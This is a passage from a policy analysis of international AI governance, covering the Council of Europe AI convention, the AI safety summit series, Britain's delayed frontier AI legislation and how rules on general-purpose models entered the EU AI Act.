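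4. Exclusion of observers. Governments move the drafting to a closed room. Campaigners know that they have been shut out, but they can no longer tell which delegation deleted a clause.
5. Carve-outs. A reader of the final text can see the exemption but often not who asked for it.
6. Replacement by voluntary terms. A duty becomes a guideline, or its detail moves to a separate document that binds nobody.
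7. Delay. A government asks for more time to consult, to obtain a mandate or to finish a related law.
8. Failure to ratify. A government signs and then does nothing, and there is no meeting at which anyone has to explain why.

Each of these tactics except the open veto can also have an innocent explanation. Closed meetings, for example, can make compromise easier. Advocates can also move to a different forum from the one they started in. When French President François Mitterrand refused to sign government ordinances, the right-wing majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

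### The Council of Europe starts work on a treaty

The negotiations that produced the Council of Europe's AI convention involved most of these methods but no open veto. Two reluctant parties, the United States and the European Union, objected to different things.

The treaty got onto the agenda with little resistance. The Council of Europe had been examining the social effects of AI since the mid-2010s, and in September 2019 its ministers set up a preparatory committee, the CAHAI, to study whether a treaty was feasible. Only member states could make decisions, but observer governments, companies, academics and campaigners could speak, submit text and join working groups. In its feasibility study of December 2020, the committee recommended a new binding convention rather than a voluntary instrument or an update of existing treaties. Respondents to a public consultation in 2021 broadly supported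 that choice, Hoxtell reports, but disagreed on whether to regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be. In December 2021 the committee published what it proposed the treaty should contain, and its mandate then ended.

A negotiating committee, the CAI, took over in January 2022 and first met that April. It made little progress for most of the year because European Commission officials deliberately slowed it down. The EU was still arguing over its own AI Act and did not want to agree to a treaty that might contradict it. The Commission also had no formal mandate to negotiate for the member states until November 2022, and serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023. The delay annoyed other delegations. The Commission wanted the Act settled first so that it could carry the Act's ideas into the treaty, and was not trying to stop the treaty altogether. It largely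 succeeded, and the treaty, like the Act, has duties that vary with the level of risk.

### Closed drafting

In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The news site Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee had never formally agreed to this, but that the Council of Europe's secretariat, under US pressure, had recorded it as a decision.

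In January 2023, six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked the committee to reconsider and give them seats in the group or, failing that, let them observe. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the Swiss chair, Thomas Schneider, replied that the committee had already made its decision and invited the voting members to consider whether they wanted to change it. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld the decision. The United States had no vote at either meeting, so even if Euractiv's sources were right about September, the European governments could have admitted the organisations in January and did not.

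Schneider defended the arrangement by saying that campaigners had helped write the preparatory committee's reports, on which the first draft was based. He promised a full meeting before and after every drafting session. Observers would receive each new text with the reasons for the changes, and could propose amendments. Government officials told Hoxtell that closed sessions were quicker and more candid, because negotiating positions had been leaking.

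The arrangement worked less well in practice. Hoxtell found that observers had little time to comment and could not consult their members about confidential documents. They often had to repeat their written comments aloud to get them acknowledged. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that closed drafting conflicted with the committee's own terms of reference. The US delegation had also opposed publishing the first draft, according to a Euractiv report cited in *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*, a critique by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the six organisations. The committee did release a revised draft in February 2023.

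Campaigners still won some concessions. In Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), organizations outside the drafting group asked governments to keep the preparatory committee's proposals as the baseline. The final treaty requires states to have measures for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell counts this requirement as a win for civil society.

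However, at its January 2023 meeting the committee agreed to put the detailed method for these assessments in a separate document with no legal force. Schneider argued that the two texts were too complex to negotiate together. A voluntary method is also easier to revise as technology changes, but it lets each government decide how thorough its assessments will be.

### Companies and national security

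Negotiators disagreed most over whether the rules should bind private companies. The US delegation made clear from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed this position. In Hoxtell's account, the Biden administration did want a treaty to establish what democracies should and should not do with AI, partly as a counterweight to China. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and Biden's executive order applied mainly to federal agencies, so US negotiators had little authority to commit private firms to anything.

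Negotiators considered two models. Under "opt-out", the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. Under "opt-in", it would cover them only if a state chose to include them. The Commission wanted opt-out, which was closer to the AI Act. In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

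Four of the five objectors were not members of the Council of Europe and had no vote, so the veto-player model does not quite fit this episode. The members could have adopted a stricter text without them. They gave way because they wanted those countries, above all the United States, to sign, so a threat not to sign worked almost as well as a veto. Many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation more important than ambitious terms. They could accept a weak treaty because the AI Act would apply in the EU regardless.

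CAIDP reported that more than 90 organisations and academics signed an open letter asking for the public and private sectors to be treated equally. Companies had much less to say. They realised early that the treaty would place few new duties on them, and their attendance at the full meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft came out. Campaigners could have taken this drop in attendance as a warning about the text.

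The final clause is a compromise, which Hoxtell calls opt-in and The Loop calls an opt-out. Article 3 of the convention obliges every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies. A state may do this by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to them, or by "taking other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. So a state cannot ignore private companies, but the text sets no minimum for the "other" measures.

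By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed three such declarations. Norway and the EU will apply the main obligations to companies, the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify them. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations, so the United States could sign without saying how it would treat its own AI companies.

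The two sides switched roles on national security. The US delegation wanted the treaty to cover it, because an exemption would make it easier for governments that abuse human rights to join and claim compliance. EU member states insisted that security was a matter for national governments and gave the Commission no mandate to include it. The United States eventually accepted that they would not change their position. Under Article 3, parties do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. ICT4Peace objects that a government could describe almost anything as a national security interest.

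Less prominent parts of the text became weaker too. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* reported that some governments wanted to turn rights such as data protection into general principles and to limit access to remedies. Much of the adopted text consists of principles, and it requires remedies only where a state's international obligations already do. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Campaigners concerned about frontier AI would find little in it about what laboratories do before they release a system.

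The committee finished the text in March 2024, the ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. CAIDP criticised the security and defence exemptions but acknowledged that the outcome was significant.

### Did the looser text attract more states?

The negotiators' main defence is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. Schneider argued that the rules had to be binding but leave governments room to fit them to their own legal systems. When ministers adopted the treaty, the organisation's secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said it responded to the need for a standard with support on several continents, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, called the treaty's flexibility crucial for effective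 implementation, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

The signatures give this defence some support. All five countries that threatened to stay away have signed. Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States did so on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. By October 2026, 20 states had signed, 15 of them members of the Council of Europe. The other five were among the 11 non-member states that took part in the talks. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru had not signed, even with the looser text.

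ICT4Peace expected the treaty to enter into force in early 2025, but so far only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026, 20 months after signing. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. None of the five countries that won the concession on companies has ratified the treaty, and Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

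The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts as only one towards entry into force, and it does not count towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Even if four more signatories had ratified in October 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

The delay also limits the treaty's membership, even though negotiators weakened the text to attract more states. Until enough states ratify the treaty for it to enter into force, only members of the Council of Europe, the EU and states that took part in the talks can join. Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea have expressed interest in becoming observers to the Council's AI work, but outside states cannot join the treaty yet.

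Two years is not an unusually long wait. The cybercrime convention, which also needed five ratifications, three of them from members, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. It had 76 parties by late 2024, and negotiators could reasonably hope for a similar course. If several of the five objectors ratify in the next few years, the concession will look much better.

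Research on other treaties gives some reason to doubt that looser terms help with ratification. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the design of 128 arms-control agreements was related to the share of signatories that had not ratified them. That share was not significantly related to the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether the agreement had two parties or many. If anything, it was slightly smaller for treaties with more demanding verification. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters more. The United States, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 Trump announced that he was withdrawing from it.

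This two-day research exercise is a limited test of the negotiators' argument because it measures only what happens after states sign, so it can't detect a treaty so strict that they refused to sign. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that an army cannot relocate to escape an inspection, whereas a company can move to a country with laxer rules. Their result still suggests that a concession that wins a signature may do nothing for ratification. A US president can decide to sign, but ratification takes two-thirds of the Senate, and the AI convention opened for signature only two months before the election that returned Trump to office. If the Commission had not slowed the talks in 2022, the Biden administration might have had longer to seek ratification, though it probably would still have lacked the votes.

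The result so far resembles the worst outcome in the five-state example, in which the others lower their demands for a state that then fails to join. But the harm is smaller than in the example, because the EU and Norway have committed to covering companies anyway. The harm is greatest in countries that would have signed a stricter treaty and changed their laws because of it, and nobody knows how many there are. Writing in The Loop about a future UN agreement, Mahmoud Javadi says he would rather have a strong binding treaty with fewer members and try to expand it later.

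A weak treaty can also grow stronger after it enters into force, and the negotiators left room for additional agreements on specific subjects. Amending the convention itself will be difficult because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. If the United States ratified, it would gain a formal veto over amendments, which it never had over the original text.

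## Why did the 2023 summits produce no binding rules?

Britain started a separate series of AI summits while the Council of Europe's negotiators were arguing over a treaty, and nobody proposed a treaty at the summits. The first was held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Heads of government attended, companies made promises, and several countries founded institutes to test AI models, but none of the summits placed a legal duty on developers.

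### From open letters to Downing Street

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They also asked for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm caused by AI. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no major laboratory paused.

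On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a shorter statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. It was easy for the company heads to sign because it contained no demand. In Kingdon's terms, the statement helped establish a problem but gave officials no proposal to attach to it.

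The British government already had a policy that did not involve a new law. A week after the March letter, it published a white paper asking existing regulators to apply five general principles to AI. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies at Downing Street, and on 7 June, during a visit to Washington, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The warnings may well have influenced him, but he also wanted to make Britain a centre of the AI industry after Brexit, and hosting a summit would help with that.

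Some people who feared catastrophe had excellent access. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* that April about a race to "God-like AI", became chair of the government's new AI taskforce in June. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were on the summit's guest list. The organisers also invited the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which work on a wider range of harms.

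The second day's meeting was smaller. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that meeting, lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, including Amazon Web Services and xAI. It lists no campaign groups or trade unions.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations complained to Sunak that it marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated their letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit "a closed-door event" preoccupied with remote risks, as quoted by UNI Global Union. Kate Bell of the TUC pointed out that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, as quoted in Open Rights Group's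 *Letter to Rishi Sunak*. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, wrote in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* that the main discussions included only "a very few selected representatives from civil society".

Inviting more participants probably would not have produced a binding agreement, given Britain's policy as host, but it might have changed what people asked Britain to do at home. Britain could regulate hiring software without any other country's consent, whereas extinction risk, which dominated the summit, gave ministers a good reason to wait for other countries.

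### What Bletchley was designed to do

Twenty-eight countries and the EU affirmed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring its safety, including through testing. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but the declaration has no procedure for checking whether developers do so.

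The practical results were more substantial. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The governments and companies at the smaller meeting agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. China signed the declaration but is not among the governments listed in the testing statement. Governments also commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the full report in January 2025.

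Sunak never planned for the summit to produce a law. In a speech on 26 October he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the purpose was to "identify next steps". There would not have been time to negotiate a treaty anyway, since less than five months passed between the announcement and the summit, while the Council of Europe's negotiating committee needed more than two years. Sunak had also invited China, over the objections of some in his own party. China's presence made the declaration more impressive, but by the logic of veto players it would have made a binding text much harder to agree.

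The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had started a parallel process in Hiroshima in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. On 30 October its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Its eleven actions include testing for risks, reporting publicly on what a system can do, securing it against theft and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, later added a questionnaire so that outsiders could compare what companies were doing, and about twenty organisations had published answers by spring 2025. President Biden issued his executive order on AI on the same day as the code. Within one week, three sets of leaders had visibly responded to public concern, but only the American response had any legal force.

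### The later summits change the subject

Each host chose its own agenda, and safety took up less of it over time.

| Summit | What the host emphasised | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic risks from frontier AI | A declaration, safety institutes, testing arrangements and a scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Companies' safety commitments and a network of safety institutes |
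| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, AI in the public interest and energy use | A statement that the US and the UK declined to sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Adoption and benefits for developing countries | A broad declaration and promises from companies to share data on how people use AI |

The Seoul summit came closest to producing a rule for developers. Sixteen companies, including one from China and two from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish, before the next summit, a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds. The commitments are worded like a binding rule, with a duty, a deadline and a condition for stopping, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it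 has crossed them.

The French government renamed the Paris event the AI Action Summit. The US and Britain refused to sign its statement, for largely different reasons. Vice President Vance attacked excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. Later that week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to security and crime, dropping bias.

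More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Support had grown from 28 countries as the demands on frontier developers shrank. Part of the growth reflects longer guest lists, and a summit on AI adoption gives poorer countries more reason to come. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

Governments kept the promises they could carry out themselves by founding the institutes, publishing the scientific report and holding the follow-up meetings. Companies have a mixed record. At the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed at Seoul had published frontier safety policies, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The poor grades in the tracker cited by CSIS suggest that published policies can also be thin. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking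 its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March, weeks before it published detailed safety information. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The dispute went no further because the commitments did not appoint anyone to judge compliance.

Pre-release testing is the best example of how far a voluntary arrangement can go. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had yet to give the British institute access to models before release. Access then improved, and by the end of the year the institute had tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before launch. Access became uncertain again in September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the British testers out. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director,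 told MPs that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to that model. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them.

By October the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The companies had mostly kept their promise for two years, but it then turned out to depend on the US government, which had never made that promise to Britain in any binding form.

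### Britain's missing bill

Britain, the host country, could make binding rules on its own through an act of Parliament. In February 2024, Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once the risks were better understood. Labour went further in its manifesto for the election that July, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

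After Labour won a Commons majority of more than 150, its pledge immediately became vaguer. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would come within a year. It would turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. In terms of the six stages, the proposal was on the agenda, but ministers never published a text.

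The reasons for the delay changed over time. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had held back the bill to align with the Trump administration and because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June it reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, after a long fight between the two Houses of Parliament over AI companies' use of creative work. A broader bill takes longer to pass and draws more opposition. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article published 20 months after the first speech, criticised ministers for producing neither a bill nor the consultation they had announced. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, again had no dedicated AI bill, though ministers proposed "sandboxes" in which businesses could test AI products under relaxed rules, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*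 (2026).

British ministers had arguments for waiting. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports their view that existing regulators already covered AI. Most frontier developers are also in the United States or China, where British law has limited reach. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes another argument, which Narayan made in autumn 2026. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

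Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told the news site Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is very different from a ban, and a developer with enough licensed material can train freely. Copyright also doesn't help owners when companies train their models abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

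The campaign for a bill had grown well beyond the groups invited to Bletchley. ControlAI, a campaign group whose backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians by late 2025. City AM also reports that Jonathan Berry, who was AI minister during the Bletchley summit, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. Government policy at the time of the summit was to avoid such rules.

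On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government declined. Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech, and bills introduced this way seldom pass without government help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much beyond its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

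Sobel's bill also has a drafting problem because it defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system capable of seriously damaging the country's security. A regulator might struggle to show that a system meets this definition before it exists, and the definition might cover some systems that nobody would call superintelligent. The bill would partly address this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", but people would then argue over what counts as one.

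In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee produced a more detailed plan, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British safeguards. These include the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing, make companies report incidents or stop a deployment. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, companies had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they used different thresholds and judged their own compliance. The MPs asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. Separation matters because companies may share less with testers who can also punish them.

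On 19 November, three years after Bletchley, Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake led a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though they considered it highly uncertain whether systems could learn to build better versions of themselves without human help. A cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had probably used AI tools.

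His response looked much like Sunak's. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, planned a call with the head of OpenAI, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and criminals are kept from using AI. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations.

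Burnham did promise one binding measure, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will impose duties on hospitals, energy suppliers, data centres and other likely victims of an attack, but not on the developers of the AI. In early December 2026 there was still no government bill on frontier AI. The compact also needs President Trump's agreement, and he has dismissed international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

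### Was a window wasted?

Critics can argue that the summits wasted the best chance for a law. In 2023 public attention was high, the White House was sympathetic and OpenAI itself was asking for licences. The summits let leaders show that they were acting without imposing anything, and Tarrow warns about this kind of milder version of a popular demand. The Seoul commitments then gave ministers a reason to wait and see whether self-regulation worked. By the time doubts about self-regulation had grown, Washington opposed regulation and Britain was afraid to regulate alone.

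Defenders of the summit can reply that it did not displace a British law, because Sunak's government had chosen principles over legislation two months before announcing it. Of the four signs of a window proposed earlier, only measured attention was clearly present in Britain in 2023. There was no draft text, no new government and no legislative deadline. The EU had a draft and agreed its AI Act in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, so the summit evidently did not stop a legislature that was ready.

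The institutions have also helped people who want a law. Before 2023 the British government had few staff who could test a frontier model. In 2026 its institute had about eight times the budget of its US counterpart, by the Associated Press's figures. MPs used the institute's work to argue for a bill. According to commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, the institute's warning helped turn AI from a "largely peripheral" concern of Burnham's into a central one. Some voluntary promises have become law elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks of the kind that companies promised in Seoul.

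For 2023, the defenders have the better case. But their argument does not cover the months after July 2024, when Britain had a new government with a large majority and a manifesto promise, and could pass a bill without any other country's consent. Ministers could have secured a law then, although there was still no draft, but they did not, reportedly because of concerns about Washington, copyright and losing investment. The summits may have contributed by making ministers dependent on companies' goodwill for access to models, but nobody has shown that this strongly influenced their decision.

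Government papers could settle much of this. The critics are right if the papers show that officials prepared legislation in 2023 and ministers dropped it because the summit was coming, but without evidence of such a plan it would be hard to say what the summit displaced. Britain normally transfers such records to its National Archives after 20 years, so until the 2040s researchers will have to rely on leaks, memoirs and inquiries. Companies' lobbying records would also help. If they show that a firm supported licensing in early 2023 and later cited its Seoul commitments as a reason to avoid it, that would be good evidence that voluntary promises replaced law.

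Comparing countries is quicker but less reliable. South Korea hosted the second summit and passed a general AI law seven months later, so hosting a summit does not prevent legislation. However, its parliament had been considering AI bills for years, and there are too few hosts to separate the effect of a summit from other differences between countries.

The next year will be a clearer test of whether summits lead to binding law or delay it, because Britain now has an institute, detailed proposals from MPs and another international meeting to prepare. If ministers publish a frontier AI bill before the G20 summit in November 2027 and give the institute's tests legal force, the defenders will be able to say that the institutions led to law, though slowly. If ministers postpone the bill, saying the Manchester Compact must come first, the critics will have direct evidence that a summit delayed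 a law.

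## How did rules for general-purpose models get into the EU AI Act, and have they lasted?

By the time governments met at Bletchley Park, the European Union had spent two and a half years on its AI law. The first draft placed no duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products, but the final text has a chapter on these models. Many of the negotiating documents are now public, so most of the changes can be dated.

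### A law about uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft regulated AI according to its use. For example, a system for screening job applicants would have to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. European product-safety law similarly bases duties on the purpose the manufacturer states for a product.

A model with no particular purpose does not fit this scheme. Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's language model. The bank would have to show that the tool was accurate and fair, but only the model's developer would know what data the model had learned from.

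The Future of Life Institute and others raised this problem in a public consultation in August 2021, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Risto Uuk heads the institute's European policy work and helped shape the Act's provisions on these models, so he has reason to stress how early the problem was raised. But official documents confirm that governments were discussing it within three months of the consultation.

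In a 2024 article in *Business and Politics*, Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith used responses to the EU's public consultations on AI regulation to compare what businesses and other non-state groups wanted from the law. Every type of respondent had concerns about AI and supported some regulation. Businesses were less worried about harm and preferred laxer rules, and the difference was larger in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. Answering a consultation is voluntary, so these results describe organisations that cared enough to respond. They still suggest that governments with AI companies to protect would hear the sharpest disagreement between businesses and other groups at home.

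Governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, which a different member state chairs every six months. Slovenia, the chair in late 2021, made the first attempt to fill the gap. The Council's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), describes a new title on general-purpose AI. Anyone who gave such a system a specific purpose and put it on the market would count as its provider and carry the legal duties. The systems themselves would fall outside the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) points out. Uuk correctly presents the Slovenian draft as the earliest hint that these systems needed separate treatment, but the treatment it proposed was an exemption for their developers.

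France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and took the opposite approach. It drafted requirements for general-purpose systems, including open-source ones, and governments discussed the draft on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Czech presidency then softened the French approach with a September text under which the Commission would decide later which duties should apply. It would do so through implementing acts, a form of secondary legislation that member states help to supervise.

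The Council unanimously adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* notes that the provisions on general-purpose systems had not changed since September. So the governments had accepted before ChatGPT that developers of these systems should have some duties, but had put off deciding what those duties would be.

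### Parliament regulates the model itself

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position on the Act, so its members could respond directly, and they wanted a result before the June 2024 elections. These conditions opened what Kingdon calls a policy window.

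On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It would have required developers of "foundation models", its name for large models that others build on, to identify and reduce risks and to test and document their models, whatever customers later did with the models. Gstrein and colleagues report that Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, described the aim as covering the whole chain of companies involved in a product.

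Parliament and the Council now disagreed about who should set the duties. Parliament had written them into the law, so changing them would require new legislation. The Council wanted to leave them to the Commission, which could make them stricter or lighter without going back to Parliament.

### The case that companies made

Companies had started lobbying on general-purpose AI before most politicians took an interest. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme, then said in London that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark about leaving within days.

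Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside organisations in 2023. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, and civil society groups attended 12. These figures measure access, but not whether the officials changed their minds. Companies also naturally have more to discuss with a regulator about a law that will govern them.

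European firms were probably more influential than American ones in the last stage. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. One signatory was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, a new AI company in Paris. Mistral and its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, gave their governments a reason to see the rules as a threat to national industry.

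The companies had a serious case against regulating the models themselves. A developer cannot predict everything that customers will do with a model, whereas a hospital or bank knows how it will use one. Google can also bear compliance costs more easily than a start-up with a few dozen employees. And methods for testing models were changing so quickly that a test written into law in 2023 might be useless by 2025. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that legislators should regulate finished products rather than the underlying models.

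The first of these arguments has a weakness, because a customer often cannot fix a fault in somebody else's model. If a model gives out instructions for making a weapon, thousands of companies using it would each have to find and block a problem that the developer could deal with once.

### Three governments object

A technical meeting between the institutions broke down on 10 November 2023 after large member states asked to drop the planned rules for foundation models. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities, limits and testing. There would be no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if companies broke their codes. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people used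 AI rather than in the technology, the principle behind the Commission's 2021 proposal.

Spain held the presidency and had to find a compromise. Its draft of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), kept legal duties for general-purpose models but called them "very limited". Developers could show that they complied by following a code of practice, or else they would have to satisfy the Commission in some other way. A smaller group of models posing "systemic risk" would face further duties.

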